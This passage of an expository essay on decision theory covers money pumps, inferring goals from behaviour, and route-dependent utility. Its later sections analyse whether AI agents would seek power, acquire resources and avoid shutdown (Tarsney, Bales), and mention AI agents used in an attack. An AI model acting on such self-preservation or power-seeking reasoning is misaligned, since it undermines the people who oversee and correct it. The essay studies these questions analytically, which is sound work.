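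On Mamou's view, transitivity therefore still has some content, because it limits what people may prefer given what they care about. But we cannot tell whether Herb satisfies it just by watching him trade. As with Sylvester the dentist, we need other evidence of what he values.

### When a round trip is a loss

We also need to know what people value to tell whether they have been money-pumped. AI Impacts gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller has not been pumped, despite being back at the starting point and poorer by two fares, because they wanted to spend some time in Paris, and being at home after the trip is a different outcome from never having left. The academic who bribed the dean made similar trades, paying to leave a position and return to it, but got nothing in return, because holding the other contracts for a few minutes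 was of no value to them.

Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that Humeans who accept Mamou's solution must therefore either stop using money pumps to justify the axioms or accept Broome's conclusion.

To see why, suppose that Maurice plans to stay at home and a tour operator tries the dean's improved scheme on him. The operator first offers to leave him alone for $20. If he refuses, the operator will offer Rome, and if he refuses that too, mountaineering. Maurice reasons backwards. He would accept the mountaineering trip to avoid being a coward, so he would accept Rome rather than let the operator make that last offer. His first decision is therefore between going to Rome and paying $20 to stay at home, and he pays the $20.

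If the outcomes are just holidays, Maurice has paid for something he could have had for free by refusing every offer. But that would have meant turning down mountaineering, and staying at home with cowardice is his least preferred outcome. By his own description, he paid $20 to stay at home without cowardice, which he could not have done for free. Herb could defend himself in the same way, and so could the academic, by claiming to dislike being a full professor after turning down a better-paid job. If we accept whatever description the agent gives, the pump no longer shows that anyone has lost anything, but if we reject some sincere descriptions, we limit what people may care about, as Broome said we must.

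Maurice loses money in a simpler pump even though his preferences among the four finer outcomes are transitive. He starts with a mountaineering trip, pays to swap it for Rome, and pays again to stay at home. Someone then offers him mountaineering, which makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays a third time for the trip he started with. Broome considers the trick unfair, like stealing someone's shirt and selling it back, because the last offer makes Maurice's holiday worse before he pays to escape it. Filipović replies that the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, and that if money pumps are supposed to justify transitivity, having transitive preferences should protect people from them. Like the academic, though, Maurice would stop after the first trade if he knew what was coming.

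Gustafsson accepts limits on what people may care about. An agent could resist a pump by preferring not to be pumped, but he argues that it is irrational to care about being pumped for its own sake. Once the agent has lost the chance to keep something for free, that loss is a sunk cost and should not affect the next choice. He acknowledges that this is a substantive restriction on preferences, which a purely formal decision theory would not impose. His defence of the axioms therefore doesn't help a moderate Humean resist Broome.

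A moderate Humean can still use money pumps against some people. The coffee drinker would pay to go from three lumps of sugar to two, from two to one, and from one back to three. If the drinker cares only about taste, sugar and money, these trades are a loss by the drinker's own standards, and the moderate Humean can show this without restricting preferences. But the moderate Humean cannot show that everyone who makes the same trades has lost something.

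Filipović adds that the threat of exploitation may not be very real. Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig reviewed more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms and found no evidence that anyone had used a money pump against them. Gustafsson thinks this doesn't matter, because his argument is about whether the preferences are rational, not how often anyone exploits them. In his view, people who change their preferences to avoid exploitation have learned the lesson of the argument.

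### Axioms for some domains only

Filipović's own solution is to describe outcomes less finely and to give up the idea that transitivity always applies. Outcomes would be things that people can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of the alternatives. Staying at home would be the same outcome whatever Maurice turned down, and cowardice would be part of his reasoning about it. Outcomes could still differ in their history. A stolen $100 would differ from a gift of $100, and by the same reasoning returning from Paris would differ from never having left, because neither difference depends on what else was on offer.

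Schwarz criticises economists for a similar restriction. If outcomes are bundles of goods, a utility function can represent a preference for an apple over a banana, but not a concern for what is left for someone else. People do care about such things, so these utility functions often misrepresent their values. Schwarz knows of no good way to decide what outcomes should include. Filipović avoids part of this criticism by allowing people to care about the alternatives when they compare outcomes. But this makes Maurice's preferences cyclic, so Filipović has to say that cyclic preferences can be rational.

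Filipović uses Gigerenzer's theory of *ecological rationality* to explain how Maurice should choose. On this theory, a decision rule is rational in an environment if it performs better there than other rules. One such rule, similar to what Herbert Simon called satisficing, is to take the first acceptable option. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he takes whichever comes first, so he never keeps switching between them.

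This rule protects Maurice from money pumps, but it can also make him miss improvements. If the first offer is mountaineering, he accepts it without finding out whether he could have gone to Rome. Herb likewise accepts an offer of Fiat shares, even if the next offer would have been the same shares plus $100 in cash. Such losses may be worth accepting when searching takes a lot of time or money, but that doesn't justify them if Maurice and Herb can see all their options at once.

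The proposal also has to specify the domains in which transitivity applies. It cannot exempt everyone whose ranking depends on the comparison, because that would exempt Herb as well as Maurice. Gigerenzer's standard can be used to distinguish between them, because a rule for investing performs well if it earns money, and paying to exchange shares in a circle does not. But it is hard to judge a rule for choosing holidays without asking which holidays Maurice prefers, and his preferences are cyclic. The standard works best where people already agree on the goal, whereas expected-utility theory was supposed to work whatever the agent's goal.

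Filipović presents the proposal as a brief draft and leaves the question of which rules suit which environments to future work. The proposal would also have to cover more than transitivity, since Broome raised the same problem for independence and Dreier raised it for continuity. Filipović doubts that weakening all the axioms would help, because the resulting theory would have little content. In the domains where transitivity no longer holds, expected-utility theory cannot be used to advise people like Maurice even about simple gambles, because no utility function represents their preferences among the prizes.

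## When attributing a utility function is informative

People use utility functions to predict behaviour as well as to recommend choices. If we attribute to a chess program a utility function that ranks winning highest, we can predict that it will take an undefended queen, even in a position nobody has seen before. A function that gives the highest utility to whatever the program does, or the same utility to every outcome, would fit its play just as well but would not predict a move. We can compare these functions by how briefly they describe the behaviour, how well they predict it, and whether the agent internally represents and uses them.

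### Short goals and long tables

Suppose a heater is either on or off in each of 1,000 minutes, and we know the room's temperature in each minute. Recording what the heater did takes 1,000 bits, one per minute. A utility function that rewards the heater for doing exactly what it did contains the same record, so using it saves nothing. But if we can write "keep the room at 20 degrees", with instructions for working out when heating would help, in 200 bits, and this correctly tells us whether the heater was on in every minute, we save 800 bits.

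There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables but fewer than 2²⁰¹ descriptions of 200 bits or less, so fewer than one table in 2⁷⁹⁹ has a description this short. If we chose the description language before seeing the behaviour, the fit is very unlikely to be luck.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats it as an expected-utility maximiser. The essay considers Shah's example of a robot that just twitches, which does not meet this condition. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot perfectly. A program that models the whole world and picks whatever action maximises a utility function on which twitching is best would be longer and no more accurate.

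The essay also considers a more practical version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as a maximiser is your best way of predicting it. Shah replied that many people without technical training can best understand a laptop by supposing that it wants something, yet they need not worry about laptops taking over the world.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a probability. It calls a system a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo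 only reacts to the board, but it is easier to describe as an agent, because "win at Go" is simpler than the huge list of numbers that makes up its rule.

If we start by considering the two descriptions equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each term on the right is an average over many hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle wanted to reach a particular balloon and took a best step towards it with some fixed probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The device hypotheses were rules that made each move depend only on the previous move and what was in front of the triangle. There are about 280 trillion such rules, even without allowing for random errors. The likelihoods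 they report imply the following odds.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The roundabout trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would rarely have reached it. Both descriptions fit the random moves badly, and the device description is preferred only because it fits slightly better.

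The odds also depend on which goals we consider. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description was more probable if the triangle's goal had to stay the same throughout, but the agent description was much more probable if the goal could change occasionally. If the researchers had allowed a separate goal for every possible path, with all of these goals equally likely, the agent description would have predicted the triangle's path no better than random guessing.

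Agent and device descriptions become harder to tell apart if a device can be any program, because the program can contain a goal and instructions for pursuing it. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of those instructions to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for their running time, which increases the penalty on devices that contain a planner.

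### Goals and errors

People make mistakes, so we cannot infer what they want from what they do unless we also know how they go wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. Any reward function fits the person's behaviour if paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the person's actual policy.

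Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of these pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits, so we can't exclude them all as contrived. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines Shah's function, which rewards the person for following their policy, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A third combines the same function, multiplied by −1, with a planner that always takes the action with the lowest reward.

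They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. We can get the person's policy from any pair that fits by applying its planner to its reward function. A few more lines of code then turn that policy into any of the three contrived pairs. This works even for the simplest pair that fits, so the shortest program for each contrived pair is at most slightly longer than the one for that pair.

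We can also write Shah's function for the heater without a 1,000-bit table, by giving a reward of 1 for "whatever would keep the room at 20 degrees" and 0 for anything else. This takes little more than 200 bits. We can therefore infer from a short description that there is a pattern in the behaviour, but not whether the pattern belongs in the reward function or in the planner.

We can also reverse both the goal and the way of choosing in a sensible description without changing its predictions. Suppose a chess player wants to win but sometimes blunders. We can predict exactly the same moves by supposing that the player wants to lose but chooses moves as if trying to win, with the same blunders. The second description adds only two minus signs. Asking the player would not tell us which description is right, because the answers are also behaviour, and both descriptions predict the same answers.

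An assistant that guesses a person's reward function wrongly could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that, for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the assistant cannot rule that one out.

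Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible description of a person is longer than the contrived ones. It would have to record, for instance, how much irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument about the minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

In their view, we can infer goals only by making assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and observation alone cannot provide them. People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. The researchers in the gridworld experiment also made one when they considered only goals of reaching a balloon. This excluded the possibility that the triangle wanted to avoid the magenta balloon and got every step wrong.

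### Predicting what an agent will do

Another approach is to measure how much a proposed goal improves our predictions. Matt MacDermott and colleagues published such a measure in 2024. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) explains it using a mouse in a maze with cheese in it. The mouse is goal-directed towards the cheese to the extent that we can predict its turns by supposing it is trying to reach the cheese.

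We can express this in bits. If every turn is left or right, recording a turn takes one bit. When the mouse always turns towards the cheese, the hypothesis that it wants the cheese saves the whole bit. When it does so 90% of the time, the hypothesis saves about 0.53 bits a turn, and when it turns at random, the hypothesis saves nothing. A constant utility function also saves nothing, because it makes both turns equally good.

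Rajcic and Søgaard object that a definition like this may attribute goals to things that cannot affect them. If there is no cheese in the maze, no route is better than any other, so wandering at random is optimal. A stone in place of the mouse cannot move, so whatever it does is optimal too. They acknowledge that MacDermott and colleagues may have already answered the stone example by proving that a system has zero goal-directedness towards a utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest possible score in such cases, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. But zero is the right score for a measure of predictive value, because assuming that a stone wants cheese does not help us predict what it will do.

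The objection is stronger when it is unclear what the mouse can affect. Suppose a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. If only the final state matters, the mouse's choices make no difference, but they might if we also count how long the mouse takes to fall in.

It is also hard to say exactly which goal we have found. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. We can tell some of these goals apart by changing what is in the maze, but we can always draw finer distinctions than we have tested.

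Changing the environment also shows whether an agent responds to what its actions achieve. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, note that anything counts as an agent if it is assigned a constant utility function. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would behave differently under at least two arrangements of the system around it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat makes it colder. The goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" predicts the thermostat's behaviour only when it is connected to a heater. To keep succeeding after such changes, an agent would need a model of what its actions do.

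If we already know what an agent wants, its choices can reveal its model of the world. Levine describes an agent that must choose between two treatments when a hidden factor determines which works. We vary the probability that the factor is present, tell the agent that probability, and watch when it changes treatment. Suppose the agent believes that treatment A cures 90% of patients with the factor and nobody without it, while treatment B works equally well for everyone. If the agent cares only about cures and switches from B to A when the probability reaches 2/3, it must believe that B cures 60% of patients (0.9 × 2/3).

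We cannot draw this conclusion if we don't know what the agent wants. An agent that believed B cured only 45% of patients would switch at the same point if it considered A's side effects 0.15 times as bad as a cure is good. As Levine notes, we cannot recover both goals and beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions.

### Looking inside the agent

We might settle some of these questions by examining how the agent works. On this view, a utility function is more than a convenient summary if something in the agent represents it and is used to make choices. For example, the position of a thermostat's dial represents a temperature, and turning the dial changes the temperature at which the thermostat starts heating. A twitching robot may contain nothing that corresponds in this way to a utility function for twitching.

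Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other are arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will let the other choose. We can expect the second couple to settle their argument and drive off. Knowing what is going on inside the cars helps us predict behaviour we couldn't have predicted by watching them from outside.

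Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can find goals this way. Different systems may pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so what we learn from one may not apply to another. An agent may also lack a full representation of its goal. For example, a mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow.

They also report an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but this classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. But these networks sorted data points and never had to choose actions to achieve an outcome. The experiment also compared only the networks' weights. It did not examine what happens inside a network as it runs, or how changing one of its parts affects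 its output, which is how we find out what a thermostat's dial does.

### Whether consistency leads to goals

Some writers on AI risk have argued that advanced systems will have consistent preferences and will therefore pursue goals, which could be dangerous. Shah replies that consistency alone does not imply goal-directed behaviour, because even the twitching robot maximises some utility function. Grace accepts this logical point but argues that consistency can still make goal-directed behaviour more likely, because an agent whose actual preferences conflict is under pressure to change them.

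Grace imagines an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. We could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this series of transactions. But if it wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, and weighs them differently each time, both it and its designers have a reason to revise its preferences. More consistent assistants may also outcompete it.

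Grace expects such revisions to leave an agent with much the same goals as before. An agent indifferent to trading a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start wanting some exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and get more of what it values, which makes it more goal-directed. Grace presents these as guesses and does not know how strong the pressure is. People still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

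Bales gives several reasons to think the pressure to be consistent has limits. Companies compete fiercely, yet their boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if every director's preferences are transitive. Agents gain nothing by protecting themselves against trades that nobody will offer. Even perfectly consistent agents can lose out to fraud, threats and better-informed investors, so effort spent on consistency might do more good elsewhere.

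An AI system may even have a reason to avoid building a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with transitive preferences would have to lack at least one of these preferences. A successor that preferred A to C might pay to exchange C for A, which the original system would regard as paying to become worse off. Bales still accepts that development may push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, particularly in situations they often face.

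Richard Ngo, another writer on AI risk, objected that Grace had not explained what it means for a real system to be a maximiser. Grace suggested that part of a system may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo replied that this defines preferences by behaviour again, which brings back the problem Shah identified.

Ngo compared utility to "health points" in a video game, where a character dies when its points run out. We could prove theorems about health points in games, and something about real people also determines whether they survive an injury. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not know what to build. Another commenter answered that a scale predicting how much damage different injuries do would greatly help doctors decide which patients to treat first.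 Ngo agreed that it could help with that decision, but not with understanding how a liver works. Similarly, utility functions may help us predict an agent's choices without telling us how it makes them.

Shah also replied to Grace and agreed that the argument works for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things. He denied only that a system must care about something just because it is intelligent. He thought it plausible, for instance, that an extremely capable expert system might not care about anything. Grace largely agreed, and thought the pressure towards consistency probably disappears in systems with no goals.

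Whether a system has goals therefore depends on how people build and use it. Many AI systems now act as agents. Levine mentions an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents pursued a goal that another AI agent had given them. Describing such systems as having goals helps predict their behaviour, whether or not any argument about consistency explains why they have goals.

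### What the maximiser model predicts

Bales argues that knowing that future AI systems would maximise expected utility would tell us nothing about what they would do unless we also restricted what they may want and believe. For example, even if we know that a chess player wants only to win, we cannot predict its moves if it may believe anything, such as that its opponent will resign when offered a free queen.

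The restrictions must also be true of the systems whose behaviour we want to predict. Bales suggests that we could study current methods for building AI and assume that similar methods will produce future systems. We could also argue that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. Suppose an AI system gains one unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, at any time and in any place. It can always gain more by winning more games, so it has a reason to stay in operation and acquire resources. We can predict this because we know both that it maximises expected utility and how broad its goal is.

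But the original argument was attractive partly because it seemed to offer predictions from almost no assumptions about AI. Bales considers it a serious drawback to need detailed knowledge of future systems first. Once we have that knowledge, we might also predict the systems well enough by asking what they want and how they could get it, without assuming that they maximise expected utility exactly. Bales recommends using expected-utility theory alongside such informal reasoning and other models, including game theory.

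### Utility functions drawn at random

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes some predictions without knowing an agent's goals by restricting what its utility function can depend on. The agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. Its utility function applies only to these outcomes, so the path to an outcome doesn't affect that outcome's utility. This excludes functions that reward the agent for its actions, unless the outcomes include what it did.

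Tarsney then supposes that the utility function is random, subject to three conditions. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes must not change a function's probability, so that the method favours no outcome in advance. Every range of possible functions must have a nonzero probability. Finally, functions that assign every outcome the same utility must have a probability of zero, since an agent with such a function would have no goals.

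For example, suppose an agent can go left, where it can choose between outcomes 1 and 2, or right, where it gets outcome 1. If it prefers outcome 2, it goes left. If it prefers outcome 1, both directions are equally good and it picks one at random. As long as the two outcomes never have the same utility, each preference has probability 1/2, so the agent goes left with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

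Tarsney proves that this tendency is general. If one option makes available every prospect that another does, and at least one more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. The larger option is never worse, and for some utility functions the extra prospect is the best one.

Some options are better for every agent of this kind. Suppose that going right gives three outcomes a probability of 1/3 each, while going left starts with the same probabilities but lets the agent move up to ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. Unless the agent values all three outcomes equally, it can do better by going left and moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it is certain to go left.

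Tarsney applies these results to survival. If surviving and doing nothing would lead to the same prospect as being destroyed, then an agent that survives has every prospect available that destruction offers, and usually more. A random agent will therefore tend to avoid destruction, and may even accept some loss or risk to do so.

Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so we may need to know more about the utility function. Suppose an agent can either rule out one of three outcomes, leaving the other two equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. The table gives the highest expected utility the agent can achieve.

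| | Two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | One outcome worth 1, two worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.5 |
| Raise one outcome to 60% | 0.8 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to rule out the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants to make the one good outcome more likely. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will choose. Predictions based on power are more useful for agents that could gain nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is valuable whatever the agent wants.

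Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems have random goals. Their designers might train them to have goals that give them little reason to seek power. The predictions also depend on how finely we describe outcomes. If an outcome includes how the agent got there, surviving and doing nothing is a different outcome from being destroyed, so an agent that survives can no longer reach every outcome it could have reached by being destroyed.

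An agent might also care about its own actions and dislike the act of seeking power. We then couldn't be certain what it would choose, because this dislike could outweigh any benefit of seeking power. Tarsney suggests that random agents might still be more likely than not to seek power, because an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it. He leaves a full treatment of such preferences to later work.

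## Utility that depends on the route to an outcome

People care about how they reach an outcome as well as which outcome they reach. A chess player may want to win, but not by cheating. We can represent such preferences with *route-dependent utility*, a fixed utility function that ranks complete histories and not only final states. A complete history contains everything the agent does and everything that happens to it, from the first step to the last.

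If an agent's utility depends on the route to an outcome, the value of its next action may depend on what has already happened. Its plans are still as stable as those of an agent that cares only about final states.

### Planning backwards from the end

Suppose an agent acts a fixed number of times and a chance event follows each action. Let U(h) be the utility of a complete history h. For any history so far, let V(h) be the highest expected utility the agent can still achieve. If h is complete, V(h) = U(h). Otherwise,

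V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ P(e | h, a) · V(h, a, e),

where a is an action, e is an event that might follow it, and (h, a, e) is the history with both added. We start with the complete histories, work out V for the histories that are one step shorter, and continue back to the beginning. The best plan is to choose, after each history, an action that achieves the maximum.

The agent will never want to abandon this plan. Suppose that after some history it found a better way to continue. Including that continuation in the plan from the start would have raised the plan's expected utility by the size of the improvement times the probability of reaching that history, so the original plan would not have been the best one.

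This result is known as the principle of optimality. *Liberal parentalism* (2021) applies it to parents who want their children to be happy. If a child's preferences over whole courses of action never change, the child will follow the plan it wanted at the start, and parents cannot make the child happier by intervening. The argument fails if experience changes the child's utility function, because the child may later rank the same courses of action differently.

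### Getting used to consumption

Habits provide a simple example. Suppose people get used to what they have, so utility in each period is the amount consumed minus half the amount consumed in the previous period. Someone who has consumed nothing before has 8 units to spread over two periods.

| Consumption | Utility in period 1 | Utility in period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, then 2 | 6 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 5 |
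| 2, then 6 | 2 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 7 |

Both histories use 8 units in total, so any utility function over total consumption ranks them equally. Giving each amount a fixed utility and adding the two periods together also ranks them equally, because both histories have 2 units in one period and 6 in the other.

If these are the only two plans, working backwards gives the right answer. The second period is worth −1 if the agent consumed 6 in the first period, and 5 if it consumed 2. Adding the first period's utility gives totals of 5 and 7, so the agent consumes 2 first. An agent that considered only the current period would consume 6 first.

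In the second period, the agent's earlier consumption lowers the utility of every option by the same amount, so it affects how well off the agent is but not what the agent should do next. An agent that had forgotten the first period would still choose correctly in the second. In other cases, the past changes which option is best.

### A mother with one treat

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) discusses a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it outright to either, because a toss is fairer.

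No utility function over "which child gets it" can represent the mother's preferences. As with the agent who tossed a coin to choose between tea and coffee, the expected utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of its two results, so it cannot be higher than both. Her preferences also violate independence, which requires that, since she is indifferent between the children, replacing one with the other in half of the cases makes no difference to her.

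The example is a version of one Peter Diamond published in 1967. Its details aren't essential, since *Fairness, risk preferences and independence* shows that even very weak requirements of fairness before the draw conflict with the independence axiom. But as Schwarz notes in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, people who present such cases as counterexamples to expected-utility theory generally assume that utility depends only on material goods. We can drop that assumption and assign utilities to histories.

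| History | Utility |
|---|---|
| Either child gets the treat without a toss | 10 |
| The winner of a fair toss gets the treat | 11 |
| The loser of a fair toss gets the treat | 9 |

Tossing the coin and respecting the result now has an expected utility of 11, compared with 10 for giving the treat outright. (Whether this kind of redescription leaves the axioms with any content is the problem that Maurice's holidays raised.)

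If the daughter wins, her brother might ask for another toss, since their mother prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat. If this argument worked once, the loser could use it after every toss and neither child would ever get the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain that the argument fails because tossing again only when the daughter wins would be unfair. Her overall chance would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and her brother's would be 3/4. They consider this compatible with another explanation, that the treat belongs to the daughter once she has won it.

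The mother has the same options after the toss as before it. She can give the treat to her daughter, give it to her son or toss a coin. She now prefers giving it to her daughter only because of what has already happened.

### Hammond's case against looking back

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued that rational agents should not look back in this way. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Grilo (2026) posted a plain-language summary that Hammond approved. The argument concerns decision trees, which are diagrams that branch wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, and it has three main premises.

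- *Reduction*: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
- *Separability*: at each choice, the agent should do what it would do if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- *Unrestricted domain*: these requirements apply to every finite tree that we could construct from the consequences.

(Hammond calls the first premise consequentialism and the second consistency, but other authors use "consequentialism" for the second.)

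Independence follows from separability and reduction. In a tree where the agent gets C with probability 1−p and otherwise chooses between A and B, separability requires it to choose between A and B as if it faced nothing else. The tree offers the same prospects as a single choice between [p: A, 1−p: C] and [p: B, 1−p: C], so reduction requires the agent to choose the mixture containing the option it would choose in the tree. It therefore ranks the mixtures in the same way as A and B. Adding a continuity premise gives expected-utility maximisation.

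The argument also yields completeness, but only because Hammond assumes that at least one option is always acceptable. If both options are acceptable, the agent may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. In later work, Hammond again derived completeness, transitivity and independence from a condition he calls prerationality, which is about avoiding consequences the agent could have predicted it would regret.

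### Machina's reply

Howard Raiffa's 1968 version of Allais's choices illustrates what separability requires. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you get a prize known beforehand. If you draw a white one, you get either $1 million for sure or a 10/11 chance of $5 million, whichever you chose. You must announce that choice before the draw.

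If the orange prize is also $1 million, planning to take the sure million guarantees $1 million, whereas planning to take the ticket leaves a 1% chance of getting nothing. Someone with Allais's preferences plans to take the sure million. If the orange prize is nothing, planning to take the sure million gives an 11% chance of $1 million, and planning to take the ticket gives a 10% chance of $5 million. The same person now plans to take the ticket. But once a white ball is drawn, the choice is the same in both cases. If only the outcomes still possible matter to this person, they must choose the same way in both cases and will break one of the two plans.

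Someone who foresees this can avoid it by making only plans they will carry out. They then behave like an expected-utility maximiser in these decision trees, though they may still make Allais's choices when each is a single decision.

Machina rejects separability instead. He treats a risk the agent has already run as "consumed" rather than irrelevant. After a white ball, the agent still compares the complete prospects it faced at the beginning, including the 89% chance of the orange prize, so it keeps to its plan in both cases. Lotito considers this essentially the same as Edward McClennen's *resolute choice*, in which an agent follows the plan it originally judged best.

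The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is hard to understand what it would mean to choose against one's own preferences to honour a plan. If an agent values keeping its commitments, the outcomes should include that, and its preferences at the time of choice should then reflect it. This objection is stronger against the gambler than against the mother. She can explain why the toss still matters once it is over, whereas a gambler who cares only about money has no obvious reason to care what an orange ball would have paid.

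Hammond's framework can count the mother as rational if the consequences include the toss. He holds that anything that ought to affect a decision, even regret or sunk costs, belongs in the consequences. But the third premise then covers decision trees that could not exist, such as one where the consequence "the daughter gets the treat after winning a fair toss" is certain without a toss. Hammond must therefore either call the mother irrational or let his argument depend on impossible choices, much as Dreier did with Maurice.

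Machina does not need such choices, but he must give up independence for prospects described by who gets what. He must also accept that two agents with the same preferences and the same remaining options may rationally choose differently. Unless he can say which past risks matter, an agent could use the past to justify almost any plan.

### When a past chance should count

Bradley and Stefánsson suggest an answer to this last problem. They think chances can be valuable in themselves, so a 50% chance of getting something may be worth more than half as much as getting it. In one of their cases, a decision-maker can give a prize to Ruth or toss a coin to decide between Bill and Gita. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to Ruth but only 9 to the winner of the toss, because using the toss slightly reduces its value, and that giving Bill and Gita a fair chance is worth another 2. The toss is then worth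 11 and is the better choice.

Suppose Bill wins the toss. A decision-maker who looks only ahead would do better to give Ruth 10 than to give Bill 9, and one who foresaw this would not bother with the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that overriding the result would destroy the benefit of the fair chance, so respecting the toss is worth 11 and overriding it is worth 10.

The reply depends on the benefit being lost when the decision-maker overrides the toss. If the benefit remained, it would add 2 to both options, just as past consumption takes the same amount away from every option in the habit example. Overriding the toss would then be worth 12, and the best plan from the start would be to hold a toss and ignore it. But a toss the decision-maker intends to ignore doesn't give anyone a chance, so it is reasonable to say the benefit is lost.

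Some past chances leave no benefit that later choices could destroy. In an example based on Daniel Ellsberg's, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know red has a 1/3 chance. But they would rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green", because they know "black or green" has a 2/3 chance. Suppose they draw a ball and learn that it isn't green. In both cases they must now choose between red and black. They planned to choose red in the first case and black in the second, so they cannot keep to both plans unless the past affects their choice.

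Bradley and Stefánsson don't recommend sticking to both plans here, because the news has changed what people know about the chances and nothing of value remains from the earlier odds. They would rather give up reduction, the principle that a plan carried out in stages is worth the same as a single bet with the same payoffs.

### The costs of caring about the route

An agent with route-dependent utility has to remember whatever affects its utility. The mother needs to remember only whether there was a toss and who won, but an agent whose utility depends on every detail of the route needs a complete record. If either of two events can happen at each of 30 steps, there are more than a billion possible histories. An agent with preferential gaps that follows Thornley's rule also has to remember the options it has turned down.

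Observing one choice may also be less useful for predicting the next. Suppose we know that someone's utility in each period is their consumption minus some fraction of the previous period's, but don't know the fraction. If they are indifferent between consuming 6 then 2 and consuming 2 then 4, the fraction must be one half, and we can predict their other choices. If utility could depend on the history in any way, we would learn only how they rank those two histories.

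Arguments from sure loss become weaker too. Tossing a coin between Bill and Gita produces a prize worth 9 however it lands, when Ruth could have had one worth 10. This is a sure loss if only the prize matters, but a decision-maker who also values fair chances gives up 1 to gain something worth 2. A critic would first have to show that valuing fair chances is a mistake.

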